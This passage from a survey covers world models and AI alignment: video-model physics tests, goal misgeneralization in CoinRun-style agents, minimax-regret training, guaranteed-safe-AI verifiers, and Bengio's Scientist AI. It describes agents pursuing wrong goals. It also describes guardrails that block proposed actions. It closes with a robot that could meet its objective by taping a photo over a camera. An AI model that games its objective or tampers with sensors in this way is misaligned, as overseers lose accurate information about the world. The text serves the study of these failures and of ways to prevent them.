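They tested which features determine the match by making pairs of features conflict. One model saw only red balls and blue squares in training. When the first frames showed a blue ball, it turned into a blue square in the generated video, and a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests, although no object in the training videos had changed shape. In similar tests of other pairs, colour consistently had the most influence, followed by size, velocity and shape. This order may not apply to models trained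 on more varied images, since large text-to-image generators favoured shape over texture in the tests by Jaini and colleagues.

### Chains of events

Some failures may come from how a video model computes rather than what it has learned. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained models on videos of five balls bouncing in a box, where each collision affects later ones. A standard video diffusion model, which generates all frames together, made larger errors as the videos and the chains of collisions became longer, and balls sometimes merged, split or passed through each other. Longer videos of a single ball caused no such problem.

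To rule out a build-up of small errors, the researchers took the balls' positions and velocities from the generated video, simulated the correct next five frames, and compared them with the model's own. Generating the video in order, a few frames at a time, and adding layers to the network each reduced the errors. Using more than about 50 rounds of noise removal gave no consistent benefit. Diaz Chao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Each starting state has only one correct future, which a perfect network would identify in its first round, so further rounds can't replace a step-by-step calculation that the network is too shallow to perform.

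*ViDecide* (2026) reports a similar difference for puzzles, and better extrapolation than Kang and colleagues found. Its video models learned the box-pushing game Sokoban with up to three boxes and the path-drawing game FlowFree on boards of up to 8 by 8 squares. On puzzles with four or five boxes, or on 9 by 9 boards, models that generated all frames together solved almost none, while models that generated one frame at a time solved 32 to 51 percent, and 38 to 74 percent after further training. *ViDecide* interprets this as evidence of transferable rules. But the larger puzzles reuse familiar pieces and moves, so they resemble Kang and colleagues' new combinations more than their unfamiliar speeds.

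### Physics tests of large video models

Large video generators learn from far more varied material than these small models. The Physics-IQ benchmark tests them on recordings of 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. A model sees the beginning of an experiment and generates the next five seconds. The researchers filmed every experiment twice because identical set-ups never play out exactly the same way.

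*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano et al., 2026) revised the test because 69 of its 198 videos had unclear instructions and 59 contained irrelevant movements. Its score averages four comparisons between the generated video and the first recording. Three measure where, when and how strongly things move, and the fourth measures differences between pixels. Each comparison is scored relative to how well the second recording matches the first, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the moving areas in the two recordings overlap by 0.8, and those in the generated video and the first recording overlap by 0.4, that comparison scores 0.5. A model that scores 100 percent therefore predicts an experiment as well as repeating it would.

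*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) gives scores on the revised test for several recent models:

| Model | Starting from one image | Starting from a video clip |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super, 64 billion parameters | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, 16 billion parameters | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a separate forecast | 43.6 | 49.5 |

The last row shows the paper's own method, which reserves part of the network's internal description for a forecast of the scene. A separate network, trained to predict the features of future frames instead of their pixels, supplies the initial forecast. The method added only 0.45 percent more parameters but raised the smaller Cosmos model's score slightly above the larger one's. Across all the models tested, it raised scores by 1.5 to 6.3 points. The gain was almost 10 points in another comparison, but those models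 had trained on the same 66 experiments filmed from a different angle.

These scores measure agreement with a recording, so they can't show which laws a model has learned. Rädsch and colleagues' revisions also changed the ranking of six models considerably. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) instead uses automatically generated questions about each video. OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, both released in 2025, scored 0.95 and 0.98 on whether the right objects appeared, but 0.69 and 0.68 on physics.

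More video may not be enough to close this gap. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, Motamed (2026) argues that a model that learns only from video can't test the effects of its own actions, as a child playing with toys can, and so has great difficulty telling causes from correlations. Zhu is more optimistic about broad predictive training, because internet text describes many actions and their consequences. A language model may therefore acquire knowledge of the world implicitly, and training through interaction can strengthen it.

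### World models written as programs

A program can express a rule directly. For example, the line "new position = old position + velocity" is correct at any speed, including the speeds at which Kang and colleagues' video models failed. Several systems therefore search for a program or a set of object rules that explains their observations.

WorldCoder has a language model write a Python program that predicts how each action changes the environment, and revises the program as the agent gains experience. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the agent can plan by running this code without calling the language model again. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can also inspect such a program, replay it and check it independently.

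A single long program that models a complicated game can be hard to find. *PoE-World* (2025) instead combines many small programs by multiplying their predictions. If one program predicts that a ball will keep moving and another that nothing can enter a wall, only outcomes that are possible under both keep a high probability. The system learned the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from brief demonstrations, then played both games and new versions with the same kinds of objects in different arrangements. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player first scores by collecting a key, which the demonstration did not include. Of the methods tested, which included WorldCoder, only PoE-World collected the key, and it did so in both the original and the rearranged game.

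*AXIOM* (2025) uses no language model. One component divides the image into objects and adds new objects as they appear, a second learns typical motions such as falling, sliding and bouncing, and a third learns how objects affect one another. AXIOM updates all three after every frame. Its benchmark allows only 10,000 interactions per game, whereas the taxi, orbit and video models learned from tens of thousands to tens of millions of examples.

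But these systems need little data partly because they start with built-in knowledge. AXIOM's designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in a limited number of ways, which suits simple games better than smoke or cloth. PoE-World also describes a game through objects and their attributes. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work on orbits by Lemos and colleagues, whose network did recover Newton's law of gravity, but only with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

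WorldCoder and PoE-World also rely on language models trained on text about physics and video games, so their few demonstrations are only a small part of the data they depend on. This supports Zhu's view of broad predictive training, since a predictive model supplies the rules. Because those rules are written as code, they can be tested against observations and applied consistently.

Hybrid systems are designed to extend this approach to realistic scenes. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent tracks the world's state in a program, and a video model turns that state into detailed images. The program can keep a ball's shape and position fixed while the video model supplies its appearance. In WorldCoder, the code also defines the reward that the agent plans to obtain, so a mistake in the reward code can give the agent the wrong goal even if the simulator is accurate.

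## Goal misgeneralization in agents with world models

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the levels skilfully but usually ran past it.

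### What the CoinRun agents learned

The training levels varied widely in layout, but this did not help because the coin's position never varied. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Agents that had never seen a misplaced coin still reached it more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they did not ignore it completely.

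These agents could have been trying to go right or to reach the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of the agent trained by PPO, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no measurable difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. An actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

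Features other than position can also mislead an agent. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then made them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests but were rewarded only for opening the chests. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered chests at test time, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

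An agent's own success can also create the unfamiliar situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a game in which shields protect agents from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them and learned to collect shields. In longer episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields they no longer needed.

### Distinguishing a wrong goal from incompetence

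A low score alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, since it may just be stuck. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces. One explanation is that the agent pursues some reward function R. The other is that it follows a fixed rule d without aiming at anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they are beforehand:

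p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) p(d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger on average than p_device. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal the agent might be pursuing.

The researchers calculated these quantities in a small grid. One program walked reliably to where the goal had been in training, and the probability that it was pursuing a goal came out above 99.9 percent. The probability was 7 percent for another program, which had memorized a single path and moved randomly when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers inferred the goal from behaviour instead.

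### A corridor with two possible goals

The CoinRun agents were model-free, meaning they learned to act without an explicit model for predicting the results of their actions. Adding such a model would not necessarily have helped, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a corridor has ten cells, numbered from left to right. In every training level, the coin lies in cell 10 and the agent starts somewhere to its left. Each action moves the agent one cell left or right. Reaching the coin after n steps earns a reward of 0.9ⁿ. The agent has a perfect model of movement, but it must learn from experience what produces the reward. Everything it has seen fits both the hypothesis that the reward comes from reaching the coin and the hypothesis that it comes from reaching the right end.

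The table shows the reward that each hypothesis predicts for an agent starting in cell 5.

| Level | Plan | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the right end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, coin in cell 10 | 5 steps right | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Training, coin in cell 10 | 3 steps left | 0 | 0 |
| New, coin in cell 2 | 5 steps right | 0 | 0.59 |
| New, coin in cell 2 | 3 steps left | 0.73 | 0 |

The movement model correctly predicts where the agent ends up in all four rows. In the training levels, both hypotheses also predict the same rewards, so the data can't change their relative probability. If the learner's design makes "reach the right end" four times as probable as the other hypothesis at the start, it will still be four times as probable after a million training levels. More generally, many reward functions can fit the same experience. An ideal learner could tell the two hypotheses apart from a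 single level with the coin in cell 2, though real networks usually need more examples.

The model's accuracy does matter in one respect. If the model left out the coin, the agent could not consider the right hypothesis.

### When a better model makes things worse

Some agents learn a transition model and a separate reward model. PlaNet, for example, imagines many sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, and adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use this design to argue that better prediction can be harmful. If the reward model is systematically wrong, a more accurate transition model makes the agent more competent at reaching the wrong goal.

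Suppose the agent in the corridor has learned to value the right end, and that in a new building the corridor ends in a staircase. Falling down the stairs carries a penalty of 5. An agent with a poor transition model reaches the staircase and falls in 30 percent of attempts and otherwise wanders harmlessly, for an average penalty of 1.5. With a perfect model of movement, it falls every time, for an average penalty of 5. The example assumes that the agent's reward model omits the penalty for falling. If better training also added this penalty to the reward model, the result could reverse.

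Ngo and colleagues present this as a reason for caution but do not test it. Direct tests of goal misgeneralization in agents that plan with a learned world model seem to be very rare. One could train such an agent on CoinRun with the coin always at the right end, then move the coin and check separately whether the agent predicts its own movements correctly and where it expects to find the reward.

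Research on planning agents has more often examined other failures. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that many agents that generate their own target states pursue targets that are impossible to reach. Adding a component that estimates whether a target is feasible improved several kinds of agent considerably. But this check would not help in the corridor, because the right end is reachable.

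The distinction between agents with and without world models is also not always sharp, because a model-free agent may have learned a good deal about its environment implicitly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that a model of the environment can be extracted from the behaviour of any sufficiently general agent, and that agents need more accurate models to achieve more complex goals. This result covers an agent's knowledge of its environment but not which goal it learned in training.

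### Agents that receive a list of objects

If an agent described the world in terms of objects, it might seem less likely to confuse a coin with a wall. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind, called SCoBots, for Atari video games. A SCoBot chooses its actions in three steps:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
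2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds.
3. A small network chooses an action from these numbers alone. After training, the researchers convert this network into a decision tree that people can read.

In most of the experiments, SCoBots got an almost perfect object list from the game's memory. They played nine games about as well as, or better than, ordinary agents that learned from pixels.

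In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the SCoBot mostly ignored the ball and based its moves on the vertical distance between its paddle and its opponent's. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with only a slight delay. The correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle was above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

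Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The scores of both the SCoBot and the pixel-based agent fell to the level of random play. Explicit objects had made the shortcut much easier to find but had not prevented it. The usual method of inspecting pixel-based agents, which highlights influential parts of the image, had revealed no problem because it marked the ball and both paddles as important.

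The explicit list also made the shortcut easy to correct. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list and retrained the agent, which could then play both versions of the game. Its average score in ordinary Pong was almost the same as before (17.5, up from 17.2), so the shortcut could not have been detected from that score.

This correction depended on someone knowing that Pong can be played without watching the opponent. Deleting an object works only if the task doesn't require it, and in the corridor the misleading feature is the agent's own position, which the agent needs to reach the coin. Adding a reward for staying level with the ball also stopped the Pong agent from relying on its opponent, but this too required someone to specify what mattered.

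Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong result as goal misalignment, but it doesn't clearly meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires an agent to competently pursue another goal. The Pong agent plays at random level once its cue disappears, which doesn't demonstrate that competence. It may have learned only a shortcut for choosing actions.

In their example from the game Kangaroo, the problem was instead the reward, as in the paused game of Tetris. The player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tended to stay there. An additional reward for moving towards the baby led the SCoBot to complete the level.

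### Simplified Atari games

The modified Pong comes from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection that began with 50 variations of 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to more than 220 variations of 33 games. Most of these make the game easier. In one version of Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road after all the cars have stopped. If an agent fails at such a task, it can't be because the game became harder.

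To check that the variations were easier, the researchers had about 130 people practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and a variation. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. Ordinary agents mostly got worse, despite training on 200 million frames. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

Object lists helped somewhat. SCoBots lost less than 30 percent of their score on nine of the games, and colour changes had little effect on agents that received object lists. But all object-based agents did much worse on most variations that changed how the game worked. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing the world as objects helps but is not enough.

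These results are scores, so they can't show how often an agent was pursuing a wrong goal rather than confused by an unfamiliar situation. The people also had a lifetime of experience with roads and cars. None of the agents planned with a learned world model, so the tests don't show whether combining object representations with planning would help.

### World models that inherit the goals in their data

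The corridor example used a perfect model of movement, but agents usually have to learn this model too. If the training data come from experts who all pursue the same goal, the model can learn the experts' habits instead of the effects of actions. Suppose every recording of the corridor shows someone walking right. A model that predicts a move one cell to the right, whatever action it receives as input, fits the recordings perfectly. When a planner uses this model to find a route to cell 2, the model predicts that a step left will move the agent one cell to the right.

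*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested world models for this weakness. The models were trained on expert recordings of four tasks, such as moving through a doorway or pushing a block, and then tested on eight variations with new goals. Statistical tests confirmed that the individual positions and actions in the variations stayed within the range of the training data, but many of their combinations were rare or absent in training.

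In the original Push-T task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In Avoid-T, it must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must place the block across the target at the opposite angle. In the reversed task, it must push the block away from the target. In the peg tasks, a robot arm must insert a peg into a slot or pull it out.

A planner used each world model to find actions that would lead to a given goal. The table shows how often it succeeded. The first three models learn from images, while the last receives the objects' true positions and angles and so does not have to recognize them.

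| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Model given true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |
| Reversed Push-T | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 81.3% |
| Insert peg (original) | 26.7% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Extract peg | 6.0% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |

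Two of the image-based models failed badly at Avoid-T, although it requires only simple movement around an obstacle. The model given true object positions did well on it, so their failure probably came from how they represented the images. But even that model did worse when the new task involved contact between objects, and it rarely extracted the peg. Giving a model accurate object positions therefore doesn't ensure that it learns how the objects affect one another.

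The Sensorimotor World Model, which also learns to infer which action caused a change, was an exception and did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T. Prediction errors can also make the problem look worse than it is. On Stack-T, the short-term error of the model with true positions was 476 times its error on Push-T, but the Push-T error was only about 0.000005, and planning success fell by just 22 points.

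Nam and colleagues tested for the shortcut directly by replacing the recorded action with other actions and measuring how much each model's prediction changed. The predictions changed less in situations where the experts nearly always did the same thing. This fits the idea that the models had partly learned the experts' habits, though a prediction that changes less isn't necessarily wrong.

Nam and colleagues also prove that certain structure would solve the problem. If each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, a new situation may consist entirely of familiar local ones. A model that has correctly learned the rule for each part can then predict the whole next state. They assume that the model has already identified these rules and do not propose a way to guarantee that.

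In AnyGoal, the planner receives the correct goal in every task, so the paper does not test for goal misgeneralization. It shows that training goals can also affect an agent through its world model. Even after someone replaces the goal, the world model may still predict as if the old one applied.

### Choosing training levels by regret

A more direct remedy is to train on the situations in which the possible goals conflict. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, developed a way to find and emphasize such levels without a structured world model. It relies on regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

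regret(agent, level) = best possible score − agent's score

Ordinary training maximizes the agent's average score. In minimax-regret training, an adversary selects levels on which the agent's regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own, is high, and the agent learns to make its highest regret small. An adversary that selected only for low scores might choose levels that nobody could solve. Selecting for high regret avoids those levels because their regret is zero.

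Suppose 1 percent of the training corridors have the coin at the left end, and reaching it scores 1 regardless of the number of steps. An agent that always goes right averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of perfect, it can stop with this agent. But on the rare corridors, this agent's regret is 1. An adversary would choose only those corridors, so the agent would have to learn to follow the coin.

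Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. Under ordinary training, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if levels that distinguish the goals are rarer than the margin of error in training. But if an agent's highest regret is within some margin of the minimum, its score on any mixture of the same levels is within that margin of the best possible.

One study trained agents in three maze games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. With ordinary training on random levels, agents needed about 10 percent of levels to distinguish the intended goal from a shortcut in the corner and chest games, and about 1 percent in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2 percent worked, so there is no universal threshold.

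All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game with a share of 1 percent, and some with less. The best was a version of ACCEL, which keeps high-regret levels and makes slight variations of them. When it could calculate regret exactly, it remained robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Calculating exact regret requires the best possible score, which a program could compute for these simple mazes but not for most real tasks. A more practical version estimates regret from the best score the agent has ever achieved on the level. In the chest game, this version of ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to score well there by chance. Its best score stays low, which keeps the estimated regret low, and the adversary fails to select those levels.

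The method also needs a way to produce distinguishing levels. When the original training set had none, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese. A structured world model might help, since a model that represents the cheese and the corner separately could place the cheese anywhere, much as Sauer and Geiger's generator put familiar animals in front of new backgrounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learned world models as a possible source of training situations, but their experiments used hand-written level generators.

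The reward on these new levels must also be correct. In the maze games, the program gives a point for reaching the cheese wherever it is. If an agent instead imagined the new levels and scored them with its own reward model, which had learned to reward the corner, the extra training would reinforce the mistake.

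## Proposals to define objectives inside an explicit world model

If a world model has variables for the things people care about, a designer can write the objective in terms of those variables rather than leaving the agent to infer it from ambiguous rewards. Research on world models usually takes the objective as given. Zhu, for example, assumes a known reward function but notes that designing one is itself an engineering problem.

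Take the robot that drove the cows to the north fence. Suppose its model has a variable for each cow's position and another for the area inside the shed. The designer can then write

objective = number of cows whose position is inside the shed at nightfall

The formula doesn't refer to north or to pixel colours. When the shed moves, the area moves with it. A colleague can read the formula and test it by placing simulated cows around simulated fields. If the farmer buys a new camera, only the part of the model that works out positions has to change. But the formula is useful only if the model's variables track the real cows and shed.

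### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees. Their approach has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of the model's variables.
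- The verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification in the model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. The verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

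The AI that produces the outputs can remain a black box. A robot that has learned to go north could still propose plans, but the verifier would reject any that leave cows outside the shed in the world model. This blocks the effects of a misgeneralized goal without correcting the goal, so the robot might never propose an acceptable plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues keep the world model separate from the AI partly because the world model may be much simpler. The rules of chess, for example, are far shorter than a program that plays chess well, so people can check them more easily. The researchers also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as a video generator, ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still.

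A proof about the model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose a proof shows that a system satisfies its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. Raising it to 99 percent requires a model that is wrong a hundred times less often. Someone also has to estimate ε, and an estimate from familiar conditions may be too low for new ones. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the system for observations that contradict the model and switching to a simpler backup system when one appears. Just shutting off the controller would be dangerous in a moving car.

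### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government research funder, has been trying to put this approach into practice since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate advanced AI in safety-critical uses with mathematical guarantees, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

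The plan has since changed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled its search for a team to develop specialized machine learning because Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann later became the director, and her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and now concentrates on making society more resilient.

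The first applications are in cybersecurity. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with mathematically proven properties, to protect the connections used by power grids and water systems. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter, but the proofs took a lot of work. Ammann expects AI to reduce that work. She plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the current programme ends in late 2027.

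Software is a relatively easy case for guaranteed safe AI, because programs follow exact rules and engineers can often define precisely what a program should do. A verified firewall would show that AI can help produce useful proofs, but it would provide little evidence about objectives that involve people or harm. Ammann notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme therefore includes developing tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

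### Modelling a complex world

A common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, though greater uncertainty weakens the guarantee. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people examine those beliefs.

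The argument from dangerous plans implies that a powerful AI could contain an accurate model, but a designer needs one that people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest that the model should instead include a range of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should check all of them. This may be too restrictive in practice. If any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car that must avoid a collision in every case could hardly drive through a town.

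Another response is to certify only the parts of a model that matter for a task. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent of a simple kind can't meet any fixed performance standard on all goals, however complex. The paper therefore tests what an agent knows about one transition at a time, such as whether pushing a gate opens it.

To measure this, a tester offers the agent a choice between two goals. Under one, the gate must open exactly r times in n pushes, and under the other, exactly r + 1 times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the agent's first move reveals which outcome it treats as more likely. If the gate opens with probability p, then r + 1 openings are more likely than r whenever

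p > (r + 1) / (n + 1).

The tester increases r from zero until the agent switches to the smaller number, then estimates p as (r + 0.5) / (n + 1). Suppose the gate opens 73 percent of the time and n is 9. Because 0.73 is between 7/10 and 8/10, a perfect agent switches at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.75. The error for a perfect agent is at most 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.05 here. If the agent is only guaranteed to achieve 90 percent of the best possible success rate on these goals, the maximum error rises to about 0.09.

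The main version of this procedure certifies the agent if its choices are consistent with the true value of p, so the tester must already know how the gate behaves. The tester also supplies the goals, so the certificate covers the agent's knowledge of the gate but not any goal it learned in training.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the idea of guaranteed safe AI, also leads a proposal to build a system that models the world but has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and a neural network, called an inference machine, that uses the theories to answer questions. Ideally, each answer is an average over all possible theories, with weights proportional to

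2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data under the theory.

Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, gives less weight to theories that take more bits to describe. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024 unless they help it explain the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes theories with hidden agendas unlikely, because describing an agenda takes extra bits. The system also keeps no memory between questions. Ngo and colleagues warned that better predictions could make an agent more competent at pursuing a wrong goal. If Scientist AI has no goals, better predictions should only make its answers more accurate.

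One intended use is as a guardrail that checks actions proposed by other AI systems. When a safety rule is ambiguous, the guardrail considers several interpretations of it. Suppose a robot must not harm the cows, and it plans to herd them with loud noises. With invented numbers, the guardrail might estimate:

| Meaning of "harm" | Probability of this meaning | Chance that the plan causes such harm |
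|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.1 | 1% |
| Any injury | 0.6 | 2% |
| Any injury or severe stress | 0.3 | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 60, or about 19 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, the guardrail blocks the plan. A system that used only the most probable meaning would estimate 2 percent and allow the plan. Averaging doesn't help if the right meaning is missing from the list.

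### The safety case for Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument that the system is unlikely to develop hidden goals. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions based on how well each performed after release.

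The argument concerns harms that would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They group randomly initialized predictors by training loss and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

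The result is reassuring only if R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because such coordinated errors are rare, and that C is small because nothing in training favours them. When the safety case came out in July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described experiments to test these assumptions only as proposals. LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI.

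The guarantee also covers only some kinds of failure. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, an honest predictor may approve its use. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or show that agents built on top of the predictor are safe. Designers still have to give such agents the right objective.

LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.

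But Scientist AI remains a proposal. In late November 2026, none of the three papers featured on LawZero's research page reported a working version. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried its methods for generating theories only on short theories in specific fields. The system must also sort its training data into established facts and claims that somebody made, but the 2026 safety case lists only requirements for this step, not a finished algorithm.

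### Matching variables to human concepts

Both proposals depend on variables that correspond to human concepts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls the difficulty of specifying such variables the pointers problem. People care about things as they appear in their own mental models, such as a healthy cow or a happy friend, but a world model can make excellent predictions without variables for these things. For example, a simulation of every atom on a farm would predict where the cows go even though none of its variables represented a cow.

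Ontology identification is the related problem of finding a human concept in a model that divides up the world differently. In a standard example, designers tell an AI to make diamonds and define a diamond as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. If the AI later adopts a theory in which everything consists of smaller particles, its new model may have no variable for carbon atoms. The AI then has to work out which arrangements of particles count as diamonds.

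Using human language in the model may help define objectives. The variables in Scientist AI are statements such as "it rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. They also consider specifications written in formal logic, with neural networks that link human concepts to physical states.

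Such networks could reintroduce shortcuts into the system. Suppose the specification requires every cow to be in the shed, but the network that detects cows has learned to rely on pasture. It may then miss a cow on a beach, and the verifier can prove that the specification holds while that cow is outside. Dalrymple and colleagues warn more generally that a measure of harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimizes for it.

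Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a model that fits the data must have recovered the variables that generated the data. The theorem about combining object slots relies on similar assumptions. These theorems usually allow the recovered variables to differ from the originals in order or scale. For example, a model might measure the cow's position from the east side of the field instead of the west. This is harmless if someone works out what each variable represents, which may take only a few labelled examples.

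Without further assumptions, a model may not recover the right variables at all. Suppose two independent causes, z₁ and z₂, each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We can define two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

v = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that uses them can therefore fit the data perfectly, with a suitably adjusted decoder, even though each one mixes the two causes. Theorems rule out such mixtures by adding assumptions, for example that the data come from several environments in which the causes vary differently, or that the decoder has a restricted form. If two things always vary together, like the coin and the end wall in CoinRun, the data alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

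Even when a theorem guarantees that the model has separate variables for the coin and the wall, the designer still has to specify which one is the goal.

### Facts and sensor readings

Suppose designers train a network to report whether the cows are in the shed, using labels from people who watch the shed through a camera. If these people always judge correctly, the network could fit the labels equally well by reporting whether the cows are in the shed or whether the camera image would convince a person that they are. These two rules give different answers if the shed is empty and someone tapes a photograph of cows over the lens. A robot whose objective uses the second rule could satisfy it by taping up the photograph itself.

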